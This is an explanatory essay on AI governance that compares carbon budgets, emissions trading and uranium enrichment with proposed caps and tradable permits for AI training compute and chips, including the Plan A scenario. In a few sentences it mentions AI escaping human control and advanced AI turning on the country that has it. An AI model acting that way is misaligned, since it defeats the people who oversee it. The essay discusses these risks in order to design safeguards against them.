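warming from CO2 ≈ 0.45°C × cumulative emissions ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes

People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1850 and 2019, which implies about 1.1°C of warming (likely range 0.6 to 1.5°C). Warming rises nearly in a straight line with total emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land also become less able to absorb carbon and heat.

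The same relation lets scientists turn a temperature goal into an emissions budget. The Global Carbon Budget 2025, an annual assessment by an international team, estimated that people could emit another 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. At the 2025 rate, that is about four years of emissions.

Nobody can calculate a budget for compute like the carbon budget for emissions. Scaling laws link compute to loss, but the link varies with the type of model, the training text and the amount of compute. The link between loss and capability is weaker still. For example, o3 has higher loss than GPT-4.5 but is more capable. Researchers have tests for particular dangers, but no general rule that links capability to harm.

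### Growth of 1% and growth of 5×

The Global Carbon Budget projected that fossil CO2 emissions would rise by 1.1% in 2025, to 38.1 billion tonnes. Deforestation and other land use bring the total to about 42 billion tonnes. If emissions grow 1% a year, they rise by a factor of 1.05 in five years and double in about 70. Training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it rises by a factor of about 3,000 in five years and doubles in just over five months.

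This contrast is a little unfair, because the emissions figure covers the whole world and the compute figure covers only the largest training runs. The computing power of all AI chips sold is a closer counterpart to world emissions. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is still a factor of about 98 over five years.

Another difference is that efficiency gains usually slow the growth of emissions but speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Energy analysts often split emissions into the size of the economy and the emissions per dollar of output. If the economy grows 3% a year and emissions per dollar fall 2%, total emissions grow by a factor of 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1% a year, so efficiency cancels most of the growth. In AI, efficiency multiplies the effect of growth in compute, because a way to train the same model with less compute also makes it possible to train a stronger one.

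### What accumulates

A tonne of CO2 warms the planet about as much whether it comes from a Polish power station or a Brazilian truck, because winds mix the gas through the whole atmosphere. The land and oceans have taken up a little over half of the CO2 that people have emitted since the 1960s, but part of the rest will stay in the air for thousands of years. Each year's emissions add to the CO2 already in the air, so warming depends on the cumulative total.

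CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, but the arithmetic in a training run leaves no comparable residue. The effect of a FLOP depends on the methods and data used with it, and the harm depends on what people do with the model. Past training compute also matters much less than past emissions. The 42 billion tonnes of CO2 that people emitted in 2025 make up less than 2% of their total emissions since 1850. If training compute grows fivefold every year, the latest year accounts for 80% of all the training compute ever used.

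Other things in AI do accumulate, including chips, knowledge of better methods and copies of released models. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worries about chips accumulating during a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. If the deal collapsed, he says, developers would resume the race with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they had when the deal began, so progress would be even faster than before the deal. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year during the deal, it would reach about 10 times its starting level in two and a half years and about 100 times in five.

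Kokotajlo proposes that, if the deal fails, the countries destroy the data centres built since it was made. CO2 emissions can't be reversed in a similar way, because removing CO2 from the air is slow and expensive. But researchers would still know what they had learned in the meantime, and nobody could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

According to the IPCC, warming would roughly level off once net CO2 emissions reached zero, but AI capabilities could keep rising after developers stopped all large training runs. Existing models would remain in use, and people could improve them with better tools, longer reasoning or small amounts of further training.

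### What a fixed cap allows

A simple calculation shows the central weakness of the comparison. Suppose a government forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP and never changes the limit. Developers keep improving their methods, and published estimates of the improvement include threefold and sixfold gains a year. The middle columns of the table show how much compute year-0 methods would have needed to match the best model the cap allows. The last two columns show how low the cap would have to be to keep the best permitted model at its year-0 level.

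| Year | Equivalent compute, 3× gains (FLOP) | Equivalent compute, 6× gains (FLOP) | Cap that holds capability level, 3× gains | Cap that holds capability level, 6× gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

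If training efficiency triples each year, after three years the unchanged cap will allow models that would once have needed 27 times as much compute. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will allow models that would have needed 216 times as much. To prevent this, the government would have to lower the cap every year by 67% in the first case or 83% in the second. In the second case, by the third year it would have to police every training run that used more than about 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-3's. The European Union's carbon market currently lowers its cap each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline. A carbon cap would weaken as fast as the compute cap only if each tonne of CO2 warmed the planet three to six times as much as a tonne emitted the year before.

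A fixed cap on training compute would still slow progress. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year without a cap. Under the cap, only efficiency would grow, so the same gain would take ln 15 / ln 3 years, or about two and a half. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, a year's uncapped progress would take ln 30 / ln 6 years under the cap, or about 1.9.

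The delay could be longer than this. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods save more compute in larger training runs, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly if runs stopped growing. A cap that also covered experiments would slow the search for new methods. But companies that could no longer do bigger runs might put more effort into better methods, data and reinforcement learning.

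Improvements in chips would make such a cap harder to enforce. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that training a dangerous model may one day take only the sort of hardware a university owns, even if it now takes a city-sized data centre. Inspectors could then no longer be sure of finding the hardware. A cap on emissions doesn't face this problem, because power stations don't shrink in this way while emitting the same amount.

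### Actors, benefits and time

Almost everyone on Earth causes some CO2 emissions, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. That should make AI easier to regulate, because a government could deal directly with the few leading developers instead of changing how billions of people heat their homes. Second Thoughts adds that slowing climate change means spending trillions of dollars to rebuild much of the economy, and that safety measures for AI should cost far less. Many AI researchers also acknowledge the dangers of their work, which few people in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history.

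The benefits of compute make restrictions on it harder to accept than limits on emissions. CO2 is a by-product of the electricity and transport people want, so cleaner technology can provide them without the harm. Solar power is now often cheaper than coal, so even companies that don't care about the climate adopt it. Compute has no such substitute, because the capability that makes a model dangerous often also makes it useful. Second Thoughts expresses doubt that safe AI will ever have a similar cost advantage over unsafe AI.

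The time scales also differ greatly. Climate negotiators work with goals for 2050 or 2100 and have revised their policies over several decades. The European carbon market opened in 2005 with a three-year trial period. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 125-fold in three years. Christoph points out that regulators at first issued too many carbon permits, prices crashed, and the market took years to calibrate. If a compute regulator took that long to adjust its rules, the models they were written for would be long obsolete by the time it finished.

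### Tradable permits for compute

Christoph nevertheless proposes a version of the carbon market for frontier AI. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and would cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for the compute they used. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

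The number of permits would depend on risk as well as compute:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier. Suppose a permit to train a model with 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million before the multiplier is applied. A company with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50 million, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million. The second company could save up to $150 million by matching the first one's safeguards, so it has a reason to spend money on safety even if it doesn't care about the risk.

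Christoph warns against pushing the analogy too far, writing that "Compute is not harm". He would use permits alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. He also expects it to be hard to decide which training runs are high-stakes, stop developers from splitting a run into pieces below the threshold, and keep governments from using the monitoring to spy on companies.

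The multiplier is a sensible response to the gap between compute and harm, but most of the policy's effect would depend on a risk estimate that, unlike a FLOP count, nobody knows how to make accurately. Developers need the permits before training, when there is no model to test, so evaluators would have to judge the risk from earlier models and settle the difference later. The average multiplier would also have to rise three- to sixfold every year to keep up with better methods.

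Christoph cites bank regulation as a precedent, since banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. But before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators gave low risk weights to highly rated mortgage securities that then lost much of their value, even though the regulators had decades of data on loan defaults. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes.

Trading compute permits creates a further difficulty. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP a year. Ten developers could each train a model with 10^26 FLOP, or one could buy all the permits and train a single model with ten times as much. An equivalent trade in a carbon market makes no difference to the climate, but this one would produce a stronger model than any of the ten, so the regulator would also need to limit the compute used in each run. The European carbon market covers thousands of power stations and factories, but a frontier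 compute market would have only a few large buyers, and a rich company could buy permits just to keep them from its rivals.

Emissions permits are commonly allocated by grandfathering, which gives each company permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026, *AI Cap-and-Trade*). If that fraction is 90%, a company whose emissions grow 1% in a year gets enough permits for 89% of its needs, while a developer whose compute grows fivefold in a year gets enough for 18%. Grandfathering would also favour the companies that already use the most compute. Christoph would instead auction the permits and spend some of the revenue on auditors and evaluation in countries that lack them.

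Bornstein and Bedi have different reasons for wanting a carbon-style market for AI. They aim to reduce the electricity use and emissions of running AI models, and to let universities and small companies profit from efficient methods. As evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency, they cite US export controls on chips, which they think pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop models that rivalled frontier models at a fraction of the cost.

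If they are right, a price on compute could partly defeat a safety policy. A carbon price rewards engineers for getting more energy from each tonne of CO2, which is the policy's aim, whereas a compute price would reward them for getting more capability from each FLOP, which would weaken the cap. However, DeepSeek is only one case, and the extra effect might be small because compute is already so expensive that every developer has a strong reason to save it.

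### The cap in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a more ambitious scheme called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues recommend the plan but, according to Rodriguez and Cox, give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

In Plan A, countries cap how many robots and AI chips they produce. Governments auction production permits, which companies can then trade. The post *plan a by ai 2040*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details. Production can grow at most fourfold a year, and by 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and chips equal to 5 billion H100s. Demand is so strong that a robot permit costs about $200,000. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the permits instead limit growth to one doubling a year,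 but that figure may refer to the whole economy.

The cap is loose by today's standards. If the 5 billion figure applies to the total number of chips in use, the United States alone could have 250 times as many by 2032 as the whole world had in May 2026. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales. The cap matters in the scenario because AI and robots could otherwise build factories and chips much faster than people can.

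Capping chips avoids some problems of capping training runs. Developers can't get around a chip cap by splitting a run into smaller ones or moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because every use needs chips. A chip cap also limits something that accumulates, as a limit on CO2 does. However, it doesn't stop better methods from raising capability, so Plan A doesn't rely on compute as a measure of danger and sets a separate ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.

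Enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten reports the estimate in Plan A that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. Consumer chips could become another loophole. If their production approached twice its current level, Plan A might extend the permits to them, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or do both, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

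The permits are also meant to provide people with an income, which carbon permits usually are not. Governments would pay out the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend", because AI would have taken most people's jobs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show that this amounts to a tax on computing hardware and robots that funds a basic income. It would reduce income inequality but leave ownership as concentrated as before. They think companies would find the permits harder to avoid than an ordinary tax, because the state sells them before anyone builds the machines.

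The LessWrong post predicts that the robot cap would slow economic growth considerably and describes this as the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Climate negotiators have had a similar dispute over how to divide a limited total of emissions among countries at different stages of development. In AI, each country's share would also affect its military power, which makes agreement even harder.

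Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, have since proposed a simpler limit that one country, or even one company, could adopt. Under the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), AI companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable. They could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. In the paper's illustrative example, a company starts at 64%. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips, then publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

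Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% divides the compute for capabilities research by 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, that research regains its old amount of compute after about 12 or 13 months. Larsen and Dean see the year as time to negotiate something more durable, and say they aren't very confident in the details. Research would be harder to classify than CO2, because much of it improves both safety and capability.

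### The case for the comparison

Climate policy has never had a precise figure for harm either. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. That range hardly narrowed for four decades, yet governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement during that time. The cost of a given amount of warming is even more uncertain. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from one tonne of CO2 at $120 to $340, depending on how much weight future damage gets, while the federal government had been using $51.

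Policymakers can therefore act on a measurable cause before they know exactly how much harm it does. If they wait for a constant that links compute to harm, the harm might happen first. Second Thoughts notes that no temperature marks the boundary between safe and disastrous warming, so 1.5°C and 2°C are partly rallying points, and that a limit on AI would be arbitrary in the same way. The point at which AI escapes human control may be an exception, but nobody knows where it lies.

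A tonne of methane warms the planet far more than a tonne of CO2, so climate scientists multiply methane emissions by a conversion factor and report all greenhouse gases in "CO2-equivalents". Regulators could similarly multiply the FLOP in each training run by the efficiency of its methods. Effective compute is already a measure of this kind.

The conversion would be much less reliable for AI than for greenhouse gases. The IPCC's 100-year conversion factor for methane was 21 in 1995 and 27 to 30 in 2021. Plausible estimates of efficiency growth in AI range from 2× to 50× per year, and the factor would differ between companies that keep their methods secret. The emissions precedent is a good reason to measure and report compute and to study how its effects change, but it is a much weaker argument for a fixed cap or for a price based on the assumption that every FLOP is equally harmful.

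Carbon markets have also had more mixed results than supporters of compute permits suggest. Christoph notes that emissions covered by the European market have fallen by about 47%, but governments were also subsidising renewable energy and closing coal plants over the same period. Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that the market alone lowered the EU's total emissions by about 3.8% between 2008 and 2016. Second Thoughts argues that many such markets have too many loopholes to do much good, and credits most progress to a mix of standards, subsidies and research grants.

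### Uranium as an alternative

For some purposes, uranium is a closer match for compute than CO2 is. Centrifuges can enrich natural uranium from 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, to the 3–5% used in most power stations or the roughly 90% used in weapons. The same equipment can therefore serve peaceful or dangerous purposes, as AI chips can. Uranium and compute also both have narrow supply chains. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them.

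Unlike compute inspectors, uranium inspectors have a physical quantity tied to the danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. Producing that from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, so 5,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, which each do a little less than one unit a year, would need more than a year. Some weapons experts think a bomb could use several times less material, but the amount required doesn't shrink threefold every year.

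Each new nuclear bomb requires more uranium, but a trained AI model is a file. A thief who steals one can copy it as often as he likes and needs chips only to run it. AI security therefore requires guarding the trained models as well as the chips.

Kokotajlo sees a political difference between AI and nuclear weapons that could help a treaty. He thinks advanced AI could turn on the country that has it, or help a president become a dictator. Nuclear weapons are unlikely to turn on the country that has them, and a president can't easily use them to gain that kind of power. If leaders came to believe this about AI, they would have a reason to restrain their own AI programmes as well as their rivals'.

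Uranium is a better comparison than emissions for tracking chips and inspecting large data centres, where a few sites could produce something catastrophic. The emissions comparison better fits harms that build up gradually as millions of people use AI, such as fraud or lost jobs. Neither comparison helps much in setting a lasting numerical limit, because both work only if the danger from a given amount of compute stays roughly the same.

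### Choosing a default scenario

Climate scientists have also argued over which future to treat as the default. In about 2011 they adopted four standard scenarios, and many later studies used the highest, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", with more than 4°C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected that RCP8.5 would require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They wanted researchers to call it an unlikely worst case. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended it, partly because it was within 1% of actual cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC later judged such high emissions unlikely, given recent changes in the energy sector.

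AI forecasters run the same risk if they treat fivefold growth a year as the default. Growth at that rate from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 would lead to about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by July 2030, eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by the end of that year. A good fit to past data doesn't show that the trend will continue, since RCP8.5 also fitted well for 15 years, when its path had had little time to diverge from more moderate ones.

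However, a lower forecast for compute doesn't necessarily mean a lower forecast for capability. The IPCC warned that CO2 concentrations could still reach very high levels with lower emissions if warming caused forests and soils to release more carbon. AI may have a similar feedback, in which models speed up the search for better methods. A forecaster who expects chips or money to run short should lower the compute forecast but still consider a scenario in which capabilities rise quickly.
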